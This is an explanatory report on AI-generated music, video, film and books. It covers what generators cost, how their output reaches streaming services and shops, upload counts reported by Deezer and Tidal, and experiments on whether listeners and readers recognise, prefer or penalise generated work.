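# AI-Generated Music, Video, Film and Books: How Audiences Respond and What the Volume Does to Platforms

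## What AI-generated entertainment is and how it reaches an audience

AI-generated entertainment is music, video, film and prose that a computer model produces from a person's instruction, called a prompt. Developers train these models on large collections of existing recordings, footage or text, and the models produce new material with similar patterns. Making a song with vocals and a full band used to require musicians, equipment and usually some money, but a subscriber to a music generator can now get one almost immediately for a few cents.

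Much of this output goes to services built for work made by people, including Spotify and other music streaming services, YouTube, TikTok and Amazon's bookshop. These services accept work from almost anyone and rely on software to decide what each visitor sees. Cheaply generated work can therefore affect people who never knowingly play a generated song, because it appears in the same catalogues and search results as everything else and often draws on the same pool of royalties.

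### What the generators make and what it costs

The best-known music generator is Suno, an American service that more than 100 million people have used by the company's own count, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). A user describes a song in ordinary words and can add lyrics. The current version, v6, also accepts audio, images and video. According to *Introducing v6* by Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), a user can swap one word of a lyric, or have a gospel choir sing the chorus, without changing the rest of the song. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* explains that each request produces two versions, and Suno's *What's new in v6?* gives the maximum length as eight minutes. Google's Lyria 3 makes 30-second songs with lyrics from text, or from a picture or video that Google's Gemini app first converts into text,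 according to *Gemini’s Music Generator*.

Shortly before v6, Suno's plan page, *Start making music for free*, offered ten free songs a day, up to 500 a month from $8, and up to 2,000 a month from $24. A subscriber who used the whole allowance paid between one and two cents a song. Fortune (2026) put Suno's output in July at 7 million tracks a day. If the tracks average three minutes, one day's output would take about forty years to play. That figure counts songs people generate, many of which never leave Suno.

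Video costs more and comes in shorter pieces. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash makes clips of up to 15 seconds. Its November release came with a 30% price cut (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*), to $0.07 per second at 720p, a basic high-definition format (杨, 2026, *谷歌 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 发布*). At that resolution, the longest clip costs $1.05. Users can draft at low resolution, correct details with further typed instructions, and pay for a 4K version only at the end.

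Runway, a video studio aimed at filmmakers and agencies, is more expensive, at $1.20 to $2.88 for a ten-second clip depending on the plan, according to *Runway Pricing (December 2026)* (2026) from the price tracker GenCost. Chinese companies are pushing prices down. 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* describes Kling 4.0, which makes 30-second clips in 4K and went into limited testing in September, and Vidu Q4, which starts at 0.09 yuan a second, or roughly one US cent. OpenAI's Sora, which did much to make AI video famous, closed on April 26, 2026, according to a notice now on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

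Anything longer than a clip has to be assembled from several. Ninety minutes of footage at Google's price would cost $378 if every clip were usable at the first attempt, which is optimistic, and someone would still have to plan the scenes and edit them together. General-purpose AI models now do part of that work. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 put together a promotional film for about $2 by writing code, finding material, and adding a voice-over and animation. In another case, a video maker gave GPT-6 Astra one open-ended instruction, and the model researched, scripted, narrated and edited a complete YouTube video. According to the column, these methods have spread in motion graphics and explainers because a shot can be changed by editing a few lines of code, but realistic footage still comes from dedicated video models.

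People can generate books with the same large language models that run ordinary chatbots. The models turn a premise, an outline or the previous chapter into prose, usually about a chapter at a time. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. A novel of 90,000 words is about 120,000 tokens, so at an illustrative $20 per million tokens the raw text costs $2.40. Feeding earlier chapters back in to keep the plot consistent costs extra. Reading and correcting the draft takes far longer than generating it, but a careless publisher can skip that work.

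### Generated, assisted, and slop

A work is fully AI-generated if a generator made it from a prompt and the finished work contains no human performance, writing or filming. It is AI-assisted if people made it and used AI for part of the job, such as mixing, lyrics or effects. For example, the singer-songwriter Ali Gatie's records are AI-assisted. He told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos and then finishes the songs with his producers.

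Some songs are harder to classify. If a woman writes a lyric and releases a song in which Suno generated the voice, melody and instruments, the song is AI-assisted by the definitions above, because human writing remains in the finished work. Many listeners would still say that a machine made it, and software that examines only the sound would have no basis for distinguishing it from a song whose lyric Suno also wrote. A recording of a human singing a chatbot's lyric is also AI-assisted, though it may sound entirely human. Any count of "AI music" therefore depends partly on what the person counting could observe.

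Slop is low-effort generated content that people produce in bulk, usually to collect views, streams or sales. Calling something slop is a judgment about its quality and the effort behind it, as well as a claim about its origin. According to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*, Kapwing, a company that sells AI video tools, defined slop in its study of YouTube as "carelessly produced, low-quality content generated using automated applications", with the aim of collecting views and subscribers or swaying political opinion. An analyst could, in principle, establish from the file only that automated applications were used. Carelessness and quality are matters of judgment, and motives mostly have to be inferred.

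Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* acknowledges that artist-led AI work is winning respect in some areas. YouTube, responding to the study, said similarly that people can use generative AI to make both good and bad content. Both companies have a commercial interest in that position, but it is hard to dispute. Careless bulk content also existed before generative AI. The AI World, a Pakistani channel in Kapwing's study, posts generated scenes of flooding in poor communities. The Decoder notes that the channel covered similar themes with real footage before the AI boom and already drew millions of views.

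### One song, from prompt to listener

A subscriber on Suno's cheaper paid plan who wants to put a song on Spotify might type a prompt, listen to two versions, keep one and change a line. Suno blocks the prompt if she directly asks for the likeness of a known artist or song.

She then has to download the song, because since September 3, 2026 subscribers can release, sell or license only songs they have downloaded, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Her plan includes 20 downloads a month and the more expensive plan includes 60, so a releasable song costs between 40 and 50 cents for someone who uses them all. Free users get seven downloads in total, for personal use only. Suno says in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) that the limits are meant to make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music".

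The limit is severe for a single account, since someone who could previously download 500 songs a month now gets 20 with the subscription. It restricts the total much less, because Suno has more than 2 million paying subscribers, who together are still allowed to download 40 million songs a month. Suno also sells extra downloads and doesn't apply the limit to songs made in Suno Studio, the production software on its more expensive plan. Its rival Udio chose what the music industry calls a walled garden, where users can make and play songs but cannot take them elsewhere.

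Our subscriber then takes the file to a distributor, a company that delivers artists' recordings to streaming services for a fee or a share of the income. Spotify and most other large streaming services take recordings from record labels and distributors, not directly from individuals. She fills in a title, the writers and an artist name, which she can invent, and adds a cover image.

Distributors can refuse AI-generated music. In April 2026, Believe, the large French company that owns the distributor TuneCore, blocked all music made with Suno. It reversed that policy in September, when it became Suno's partner. Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models* reports that all tracks artists make with the new model will become eligible for distribution through Believe and TuneCore. This gives the tracks a route into the same stores as conventional releases, according to The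 Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*. The terms Music Week describes cover artists' consent and payment, transparency tools and download limits, but not the quality of the songs.

The streaming service adds the recording to its catalogue, which is everything it can play, whether or not anyone finds it. The service can also reject the track, remove it later, label it, or keep it but not recommend it. If it does none of these, a listener may find the song through search, a playlist, a link from a friend or an automatic queue. If she plays it, the play earns royalties.

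The quality floor is the lowest standard a work must meet to be released or to stay on a service. On this route, the floor consists mostly of technical and legal requirements: a working file, accurate credits and the right to release the work. Several companies could have stopped the song, but its release didn't require any of them to think it was good.

### Videos, books and films

A video maker does not need a distributor. She opens an account on YouTube or TikTok and uploads the file, which becomes public after automated checks for copyright and banned content. The generator may reject a prompt, but otherwise only the platform can refuse the video. The platform often acts after publication, by taking the video down, showing it to fewer people or cutting off its advertising income. Google has also put its video generator inside YouTube Shorts, so a user can make and publish a clip in the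 same place.

Self-publishing a book works in much the same way, through an online shop. On Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing, the author uploads a manuscript and a cover and sets a price. Amazon checks the files against its rules and lists the book, usually within days. It prints paper copies only when somebody orders one, so a book that doesn't sell leaves no stock behind. Amazon can also refuse or withdraw a book. An author who wants a traditional publisher has to persuade an agent, then an editor, and then booksellers, who have limited shelf space.

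Film and television work more like traditional publishing. A producer takes a script or a finished film to distributors, broadcasters and streaming services such as Netflix. They usually reject it before the public sees it, because accepting it means spending money on rights and marketing. Cinemas also have good reason to be selective, because they have a fixed number of screens and showings, and a film that nobody comes to see takes a slot that another film could have filled.

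Adding a song to a streaming service takes a little more storage and displaces nothing else in the catalogue. Accepting the song costs less than reviewing it. A reviewer who listened to three-minute songs for eight hours a day would hear 160 a day, or about 3,400 in a working month. One subscriber on Suno's more expensive plan could generate 2,000 songs in the same month, so a full-time reviewer could not keep up with two such accounts. The money and effort needed to record a song used to limit uploads incidentally. Cheap generators have removed most of that limit on services with open uploads, while cinemas still have a limited number of screens and people who select the films for them.

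How AI-generated work reaches an audience depends more on where its maker takes it than on its form. A feature-length generated film that every distributor rejects can go on YouTube the same day. Serial dramas for phones fall between open uploads and commissioned television. 钛媒体 reports that AI-made short dramas in China are moving from low-budget trials towards more polished productions, and that demand is attracting many new companies.

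### What a recommender does

A music service may hold more than a hundred million tracks, but its home screen has room for perhaps a dozen suggestions. The recommender is the system that chooses which items to show or play to each user. It uses records of what people played, skipped, saved or searched for, and how long they stayed, to estimate how likely the user is to play each item it is considering or watch it through. It ranks the items by that estimate, often with some adjustment for variety, and shows the top of the list. It then adds the user's reaction to the records and uses it in later estimates.

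Much of the information a recommendation system uses comes from other people's choices. If listeners who play songs A and B also tend to play song C, the system will offer C to someone who has played only A and B, without needing any description of the music. Services also compare the items themselves, by tempo and instruments for a song or by the pictures and title for a video. This helps them recommend a new upload that nobody has played yet.

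These estimates concern behaviour, which is an imperfect guide to quality because someone may watch a strange clip to the end and regret it. Human authorship doesn't affect the ranking unless the company builds it in, so a generated track that people leave running can do as well as a recording by a band. Outsiders can see what a recommender shows them but not the full set of items it chose from. When Kapwing scrolled through YouTube Shorts on a new account, it could count the generated videos in the feed, The Decoder reports, but only Google could say whether they were there because the recommender favoured them or because people had uploaded so many.

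## How much generated material is being uploaded

The streaming services Deezer and Tidal check incoming recordings for signs of AI generation, and in 2026 both reported that more than 40% of new tracks were fully AI-generated. Outsiders know much less about uploads to YouTube than about uploads to music services.

### Deezer's daily count

The French streaming service Deezer has used its own software to check new music for AI-generated tracks since January 2025. The software looks for usually inaudible artefacts that generators leave in the sound. Every few months Deezer announces how many fully AI-generated tracks it receives a day and what share of all new tracks they make up.

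The table below combines those announcements. For early 2025, the daily counts come from MusicRadar's *Slop of the pops* and the shares from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The next two rows come from Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) and the survey announcement Deezer published in November (2025). The 2026 rows use Music Business Worldwide's database entry *Deezer* and Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). The last column gives the remaining daily uploads, calculated by dividing the count by the share to get total daily uploads, then subtracting the generated tracks.

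| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | All other uploads a day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |

The count then rose to about 90,000 tracks a day in June 2026, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). At three minutes a track, one day's deliveries would take about six months to play nonstop. The count had grown ninefold in seventeen months, doubling about every five months.

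June is missing from the table because its two figures cover different periods. The 90,000 generated songs a day is an average for the month, while the share passed 50% only on peak days. The Next Web reported that generated songs made up more than half of all Deezer's June uploads, which goes further than Deezer's own notes. If other uploads were still about 95,000 a day, the average share for the month would have been about 49%, so it could have passed 50% on a busy day.

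The latest figures, from Wendel's (2026) October announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, are the same as June's: nearly 90,000 tracks a day, and more than 50% of deliveries on peak days. Growth may have stopped over the summer, or Deezer may have reused the earlier figures, since the wording is almost identical to July's.

### Whether other uploads grew too

Deezer's announcements use words like "almost" and "roughly", so the last column of the table is approximate. Allowing only for ordinary rounding, other uploads could have been between 81,000 and 100,000 a day in January 2025, and between 90,000 and 97,000 in April 2026. The change over those fifteen months could therefore be anything from a fall of a tenth to a rise of a fifth. The dip in September 2025 could also come from rounding. Deezer said "over 30,000" that month, and if the true number was 34,000, other uploads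 were about 87,000.

Daily uploads of generated tracks rose to seven and a half times their earlier level, while other uploads stayed roughly level. This difference is much too large for rounding to explain. Total uploads went from about 100,000 a day to about 170,000, and generated tracks account for more than nine tenths of the increase.

People who record music in the usual way do not seem to have stopped releasing it, and they are not releasing much more. The totals can't show what individual musicians did. Some may have switched to a generator while newcomers took their place. Besides new human recordings, the "other" column includes AI-assisted songs, old albums that labels are putting on streaming services for the first time, and any generated tracks that the software missed.

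MusicRadar also mentions a Deezer estimate that 7% of new tracks were AI-generated in 2022. That was before Deezer had its detector and before Suno launched, so the estimate doesn't belong in the same series as Deezer's later figures.

Deezer's cumulative totals are harder to reconcile with its daily figures. Deezer says it detected and tagged more than 13.4 million generated tracks in 2025, and Wendel gives a total of more than 42 million for January 2025 to August 2026. That leaves about 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 118,000 a day. The daily rates Deezer announced for those months would add up to only about 19 million. The software may also have been finding generated tracks that were already in the catalogue. If so, the daily figures are the better guide to new uploads, because the larger total includes tracks that had accumulated earlier.

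### Tidal's figures

When the streaming service Tidal announced a ban on fully AI-generated music on November 24, 2026, its head, Robert Andersen, wrote that 43% of the tracks delivered in the previous 90 days were AI-generated. Parrish (2026), *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music, Deleting 29 Million Songs From The App*, reproduces his post.

*TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) explains that the figure of over 60%, which has also circulated, was the share on a single day, November 6. One operator delivering an enormous batch, or record labels delivering few tracks that day, could cause such a peak, so the 90-day figure is a better guide to the normal level.

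Reports also give two numbers for the generated tracks in Tidal's catalogue. About 27 million tracks carried Tidal's AI tag when it made the announcement, and Andersen estimates that the company will have deleted 29 million by early 2027. Boles (2026) notes in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* that none of the press reports explains the difference.

New uploads would explain most of the difference. Andersen expects Tidal to reject 80,000 to 85,000 tracks a day once the ban starts. At that rate, the fifteen days between the announcement and the ban would add 1.2 or 1.3 million generated tracks. That would bring the total to more than 28 million, and rounding could account for the rest.

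Houghton says the 27 million tagged tracks are 6.3% of everything on Tidal, which implies a catalogue of nearly 430 million tracks. Streaming services tend to advertise about 100 million. Tidal may be counting duplicates, or tracks it can play only in certain countries. Excluding these from the total would raise the percentage, so the count of 27 million is easier to interpret than the percentage.

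If 80,000 to 85,000 generated tracks are 43% of a day's deliveries to Tidal, the service also receives 106,000 to 113,000 other tracks a day. The same calculation gives a similar figure for Deezer, about 95,000. Deezer built its own detector, and Tidal uses one from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of the French music research institute IRCAM. A fault in one company's software is therefore unlikely to explain both high shares. However, the two counts are not fully independent, because distributors send many of the same recordings to both services.

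### Where the tracks come from

Houghton reports that 94% of the tagged tracks on Tidal came from Suno. If the same proportion holds for new deliveries, Tidal receives between 75,000 and 80,000 Suno songs a day. Suno's users were generating about 7 million songs a day in July, so roughly one in ninety reaches Tidal.

Suno began limiting downloads on September 3, and nearly all of Tidal's 90-day period came after that date. The limits may have reduced the flow of generated songs, but they did not stop it. Eighty thousand songs a day is 2.4 million a month, a small part of the 40 million that Suno's paying subscribers are still allowed to download.

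Believe's block on Suno's music, in force from April to September, didn't stop the growth either. Deezer's count of generated songs rose from 75,000 to 90,000 a day between April and June. It might have risen faster without the block, but people evidently had other ways to get their songs onto Deezer.

### Other music services

Spotify has published large numbers, but they count removals rather than uploads. In October 2026 it removed from its recommendations more than 50 million songs that it considered AI-generated spam, according to Landymore (2026), in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs*. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* reports that an earlier clean-up removed 75 million "spammy" tracks.

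Neither total gives a daily rate or a share of uploads. Spam is also a different category from generated music. Uploading the same recording of rain to Spotify under a hundred titles is spam even if no generator was used, and a person who spends a week on one Suno song probably isn't spamming. Spotify's fifty million is in the same range as the 42 million tracks Deezer detected, but it covers only the generated music Spotify objected to.

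Boles reports that Apple Music is introducing a visible "Made With AI" label. Apple's and Spotify's labelling systems rely on suppliers to declare their use of AI, according to Music Business Worldwide. A count of declared tracks would be useful, but it would miss tracks from uploaders who don't declare their use of AI, including those with the most to gain from hiding it.

### What the counts can and cannot show

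Both companies count only music that their software classifies as wholly generated. Tidal's *AI Policy*, written before the ban, says the company left out partly generated music because detection technology was limited and it wanted to avoid false positives. Tidal planned to extend its measures to "substantially" generated music as detectors improved. The published shares therefore don't measure how many musicians use AI to write lyrics, separate instruments or mix a recording.

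The counts are also based only on sound, so they probably include songs that combine human lyrics with generated audio and leave out studio recordings of lyrics written by a chatbot. The figures therefore don't show how many of the 90,000 tracks a day contain words that a person wrote.

If the companies' error rates are right, detection errors have little effect on the totals. Deezer says its software misses about 2 generated tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than 1 human-made track in 10,000. At current volumes, it would miss about 180 generated tracks a day and wrongly flag fewer than ten human-made ones. Ircam Amplify claims a false positive rate below 0.02%. Across the roughly 400 million untagged tracks that Tidal's figures imply, that rate could produce up to 80,000 false positives. These would matter a great deal to the musicians affected, but 80,000 is only 0.3% of 27 million.

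However, the companies reported those rates themselves, and Boles notes that nobody has audited Ircam Amplify's. The rates may also not hold for every generator. Deezer explains that each model leaves its own artefacts, and that it can add detection for a new tool if it has examples of the tool's output. It has made progress on recognising generators it was not trained on, but a little-known model could still evade detection more often than Suno does. The 94% figure for Suno may therefore mean that Suno is that dominant, or that the detector is especially good at recognising it. If the detector is the reason, the real number of generated tracks is higher than the published one.

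Both companies have a commercial interest in reporting high figures. Deezer has licensed its detector to other businesses since January 2026, and they have more reason to buy it if there is a lot of generated music. Tidal released its figures to justify a ban that it hopes will appeal to subscribers. Outsiders can't check either count without access to every delivery. Still, exaggeration is unlikely to explain why two competitors using different software found such similar shares.

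The 90,000 generated tracks a day at Deezer and the 80,000 or more at Tidal are probably mostly the same songs, because a distributor typically sends one recording to many services at once. Adding the two counts would therefore count many songs twice. Counting distinct songs would require matching recording codes across services, and even that would count a song twice if someone uploaded it again under another name. But neither count includes music that people post only on YouTube, TikTok or Suno itself.

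Upload counts also don't measure how much of the material people listen to. Tidal says 96% of its tagged tracks had no plays in three months.

### Video, audiobooks, podcasts and books

Much less is known about how much generated material people upload in other forms. The best-known figure for video is Kapwing's finding that about one in five YouTube Shorts shown to a new user was AI-generated slop, but the share among all uploaded Shorts could be considerably higher or lower.

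Video is also harder to sort into generated and not generated. Suno produces a song in one piece, so a single test on the finished recording makes sense. A ten-minute video might have a chatbot's script, a synthetic voice, some generated shots and a lot of ordinary footage, and a platform would have to decide how much generated material is enough to count it. Clips that people post straight from a generator are easier to classify. Google could count the ones people make with the generator inside YouTube Shorts, but for clips from Runway or Kling it would have to rely on detection or on what uploaders declare.

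A model can generate an audiobook's text or its voice. Software that checks the sound may flag a human-written novel read by a synthetic voice, but it will miss a chatbot's novel read by an actor. Podcasts present this problem too, and no single company can count them the way Deezer counts songs, because none receives every episode. Many podcasters choose their own hosting company, and podcast apps find the episodes through a public feed.

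For books, a retailer has only the text and the cover to examine. Prose doesn't contain the inaudible artefacts that Deezer's software looks for, and a publisher can disguise its origin by rewriting a few sentences on each page. Amazon asks people who publish through Kindle Direct Publishing to declare AI-generated text and images, so it can count the books whose publishers admit to using AI. New titles are easier to count, but a rise in their number doesn't measure how many a model wrote.

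## How people judge generated work with and without being told

Researchers need a separate experiment for each of three questions: whether people can recognise a generated song, whether they enjoy it, and whether they enjoy it less once they know it was generated.

Researchers test whether people can tell generated work from human work with a forced-choice test, in which they play a generated song and a human-made one and ask which is which. Guessing is right half the time, so only a score clearly above 50% shows any ability. To measure preference, researchers hide where the works came from and ask people to rate them or choose between two. To measure the effect of a label, they give everyone the same work, telling a randomly chosen group that AI made it and the rest that a person did. If the two groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference,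 which is called the disclosure effect.

A listener can recognise a song as generated and still like it, or mistake it for a human recording and find it dull. Experiments that test only whether music passes as human therefore don't measure whether people like it. The *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) points out that these experiments treat being indistinguishable from human work as artistic success, and so reward imitation over creativity.

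### What the 97% result measured

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked which, if any, were fully AI-generated. Two were. Deezer, which had commissioned the survey, announced that 97% of people couldn't tell AI-generated music from human-made music.

O'Brien's *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* describes a strict test in which participants passed only if they classified all three tracks correctly. Someone guessing at random would pass 12.5% of the time, and someone who judged each track correctly 70% of the time would pass only about a third of the time. If 97% failed, participants could have classified anywhere from 3% to 68% of individual tracks correctly.

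Only 3% of listeners passed, far fewer than would have passed by tossing a coin. Perhaps people assume that music is human-made unless something sounds wrong. Listeners who couldn't tell the tracks apart and called each one AI a fifth of the time would pass about 3% of the time and classify 40% of individual tracks correctly.

One track may also have misled nearly everybody, which would be enough to make them fail a test of three. O'Brien got the tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. Only one classified all three correctly, but 43% of the individual answers were right. Several people told him that one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and answered that it was real. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) adds that all three tracks were rock, and that the human one came from a 1970 album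 by the British band Juicy Lucy. A recording that old sounds different from a modern release for reasons unrelated to AI.

Some coverage made the result sound even worse. The Independent reported that 97% failed to pick the human-made music, but Ipsos found that very few people could classify all three of these particular tracks correctly. Picking the human-made music is easier, and a guesser would get it right one time in three.

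### Telling generated songs from human ones

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), from a Brazilian university, is a more informative test. It used generated songs that people had posted to a Suno forum on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025. In many earlier tests the researchers generated the music themselves, so their results depended on how well they wrote prompts. The human songs came from independent artists, in a collection that other researchers compiled in 2019, before Suno existed.

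Each participant heard four pairs of songs, each with one generated song and one human one. Two pairs were random, so a metal song might be paired with an electronic one. The other two came from a set of ten pairs in which both songs were in the same genre and software had scored them as very similar. A fifth pair, included as an attention check, matched the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony with a generated song whose lyrics identify it as not human. The researchers kept only the people who knew the Beethoven, answered that pair correctly and had never heard any of the other songs. That left 308 of the 653 people who had logged in.

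On random pairs, listeners identified the generated song 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing. On similar pairs, they identified it 66% of the time, and 75% when the songs had lyrics.

These percentages exclude the 43% of answers in which participants said that both songs were generated, that neither was, or that they couldn't say. Participants didn't know that every pair contained exactly one generated song. They were right in 34% of all answers.

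Similar pairs are probably easier because two songs in the same style differ in fewer ways that are unrelated to AI. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only ten similar pairs. In the study's fullest statistical model, which allows for some pairs being harder than others, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if similarity had no effect (p = 0.10).

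People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music services. Older participants did worse. Those who answered correctly were more likely to mention the voice, sound or production, such as odd pronunciation or a robotic tone.

Someone playing a playlist on a streaming service hears one song at a time, often while doing something else, and has little reason to wonder whether a song is AI-generated. Tests that pair songs at random are closer to this than tests that pair similar songs, but listeners in the random-pair tests still knew to listen for AI.

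Accuracy also depends on the generator. In *SONICS* (2024), people who heard 25-second clips recognised 82% of those from Suno's version 3.5 as AI-generated, but only 23% of those from one version of Udio. Suno's vocals often sounded mechanical at the time. *Melody or Machine* (2025) had listeners compare songs for realism without knowing their source, then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Songs from Udio and another generator, Riffusion, rated higher than the human-composed ones. The study's own Suno songs scored 1,014, while Suno songs taken from *SONICS* scored 902. With that gap, listeners should judge the first set more realistic in about two comparisons out of three.

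Suno has since reached v6, so these results may flatter today's listeners.

Most listeners can be wrong about whether a human or an AI made a track. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, asked about fifty people which of two calm instrumental pieces came from a human and which from Suno. About 80% took the human piece for AI, and more than three quarters took Suno's for human. The listeners evidently heard a difference and largely agreed on which piece sounded human, but they chose the wrong one. With a pair of upbeat pieces, 57% got the labels right. Longreads' *AI is coming for music too* (2025) describes a quiz covering twelve genres that a journalist gave to the MIT Technology Review newsroom. The average score was 46%, and in a few genres, especially instrumental ones, people were wrong more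 often than right.

### What people prefer when they don't know

People can mistake a generated song for a human-made one without liking it, so blind preference has to be measured separately. Figueiredo and colleagues describe an experiment by Grötschla and colleagues, who took descriptive tags, such as genre and mood, from songs by independent artists and generated new songs from them. Participants generally preferred the generated songs.

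When Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri played listeners unlabeled music, 69% preferred Suno's calm piece to the human one, but only 39% preferred its upbeat piece. Asked which piece better conveyed the intended mood, 51% chose Suno's for the calm pair and 12% for the upbeat pair. Of the 20 people who preferred Suno's upbeat piece, 13 thought the human piece conveyed the mood better. People can evidently prefer one piece while thinking another is more effective, which matters for music they use to relax or exercise.

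Each mood had only one pair of pieces, however, so different pieces could have reversed the result. The human pieces came from Myndstream, a wellness music company where Ray Chaudhuri works. The Suno pieces were unedited first attempts from 2024. Neither experiment compared generated songs with well-known hits, so they provide little evidence of how a generated song would do against the most popular music on a streaming service.

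*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a much larger blind test on prose. Writers trained in leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors by training it further on each one's complete works.

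Then 28 readers with the same training as the writers and 516 other readers with a college education compared a human passage with an AI one, without knowing which was which. They chose which was better written and which was closer in style. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The figures for fine-tuned AI come directly from the paper, and those for prompted AI are converted from its odds ratios.

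| Readers | Prompted AI, style | Prompted AI, quality | Fine-tuned AI, style | Fine-tuned AI, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The paper reports that trained readers preferred human writing to prompted AI writing by an odds ratio of up to eight. That makes the preference look stronger than it was, since they chose the human passage 73% of the time.

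Trained readers clearly disliked ordinary chatbot prose, while general readers thought it slightly better written than the experts' work. General readers disagreed a lot with each other, so their 57% reflects varied tastes more than a shared view. Both groups preferred the AI passages after fine-tuning, partly because the fine-tuned model used fewer clichés. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

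The comparison favoured the fine-tuned model in some respects. It had trained on everything the author had published, while the human writers were imitating someone else's style, which isn't how they would normally work. Readers also can't tell from a 450-word passage whether a plot is coherent or whether they would finish the book. Fine-tuning cost a median of only $81 per author, including the text, but it takes more effort than typing a prompt. The prompted results are therefore probably a better guide to careless bulk publishing, though newer models may write better without fine-tuning than those of 2024 did.

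### What a label does to music

Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played 178 people AI-generated music under three descriptions. They wrote 38 prompts covering 15 subgenres, from bossa nova to doom metal, and ran each through both Suno 3.5 and Stable Audio 2.0, producing 76 instrumental clips of about a minute or less.

AI had generated every clip, but the researchers told only 56 participants that AI had composed the music. They told 63 that it came from film soundtracks. They told the other 59 that they would hear both human and AI music, and asked them to judge each clip. Each participant heard 18 clips and rated how much they liked each one, from 1 to 5, and how strongly they felt each of nine emotions, from 0 to 100.

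| What participants heard about the music | Average liking | Average emotional intensity |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from film soundtracks | 3.18 | 28.8 |
| AI composed it | 2.88 | 23.4 |
| It may be human or AI | 2.87 | 21.9 |

For the table, the researchers averaged each clip's ratings within each group. When they averaged by participant instead, the difference in liking remained, but the difference in emotion nearly disappeared (31.0 for the soundtrack group and 29.2 for the AI group) and could easily be due to chance. Averaging by participant is safer because they had randomly assigned people to the groups, so the effect on liking is more convincing than the effect on emotion.

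The third group also complicates the result for liking. People who knew that AI had composed the music liked it as much as people who had to guess. Suspecting that AI composed the music may lower liking as much as knowing it did. But people tend to think well of film music, as the researchers acknowledge, so the soundtrack description may have raised ratings by itself. A group that heard the clips with no description would have helped to separate these possibilities.

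Participants who were more positive about AI in general liked the music more (correlation 0.37). Once the researchers allowed for these attitudes, personality and musical taste, the soundtrack group's advantage fell to 0.21 of a point and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that attitudes to AI outweigh information about the composer. The figures don't quite support that, because the margin of error runs from just below zero to 0.43. The original difference of 0.3 is well inside that range, so the label's effect may still be as large as before.

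In the group that had to guess each clip's origin, how human a clip seemed correlated strongly with how much participants liked it (0.78). This correlation isn't comparable with the label's effect, because the researchers assigned labels at random, while participants formed their own beliefs. Someone who enjoys a clip may decide for that reason that a person made it, and better clips would score well on both measures. Participants found Suno's clips more human than Stable Audio's and rated them 0.59 points higher for liking, so the choice of generator made about twice as much difference as the label.

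Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri came closer to testing the effect of belief itself by swapping the labels for some of their 152 participants. Among people who saw the correct labels, 41% preferred Suno's calm piece to the human one, compared with 72% of those who saw the swapped labels. For the upbeat pieces, the share who preferred Suno's was 37% with the correct labels and 50% with the swapped ones. The labels had no clear effect on which piece people thought conveyed the mood better. When the researchers revealed the swap, 29 of the 50 people who commented said that it didn't change their judgment, and 17 said that it did.

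A change from 41% to 72% can occur alongside a change of only 0.3 of a point on a five-point scale, because a small influence is enough to decide which of two pieces a listener picks when she likes them about equally.

Earlier experiments on music had mixed results. Stammer and colleagues' review describes several that found no bias against AI composers. In 2023, Shank and colleagues found that an AI label made people like classical excerpts less but did not have this effect for electronic music. They suggested that people already expect electronic music to sound artificial.

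### What a label does to stories and pictures

The evidence on writing is more consistent. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) finds that readers rate creative writing lower when they believe that AI wrote it or helped a person write it. According to *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, the evidence comes from 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. The texts included stories by ChatGPT and award-winning stories by people. In 14 of the experiments, the AI label lowered ratings by a statistically significant amount. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to run many analyses and publish only those that show an effect.

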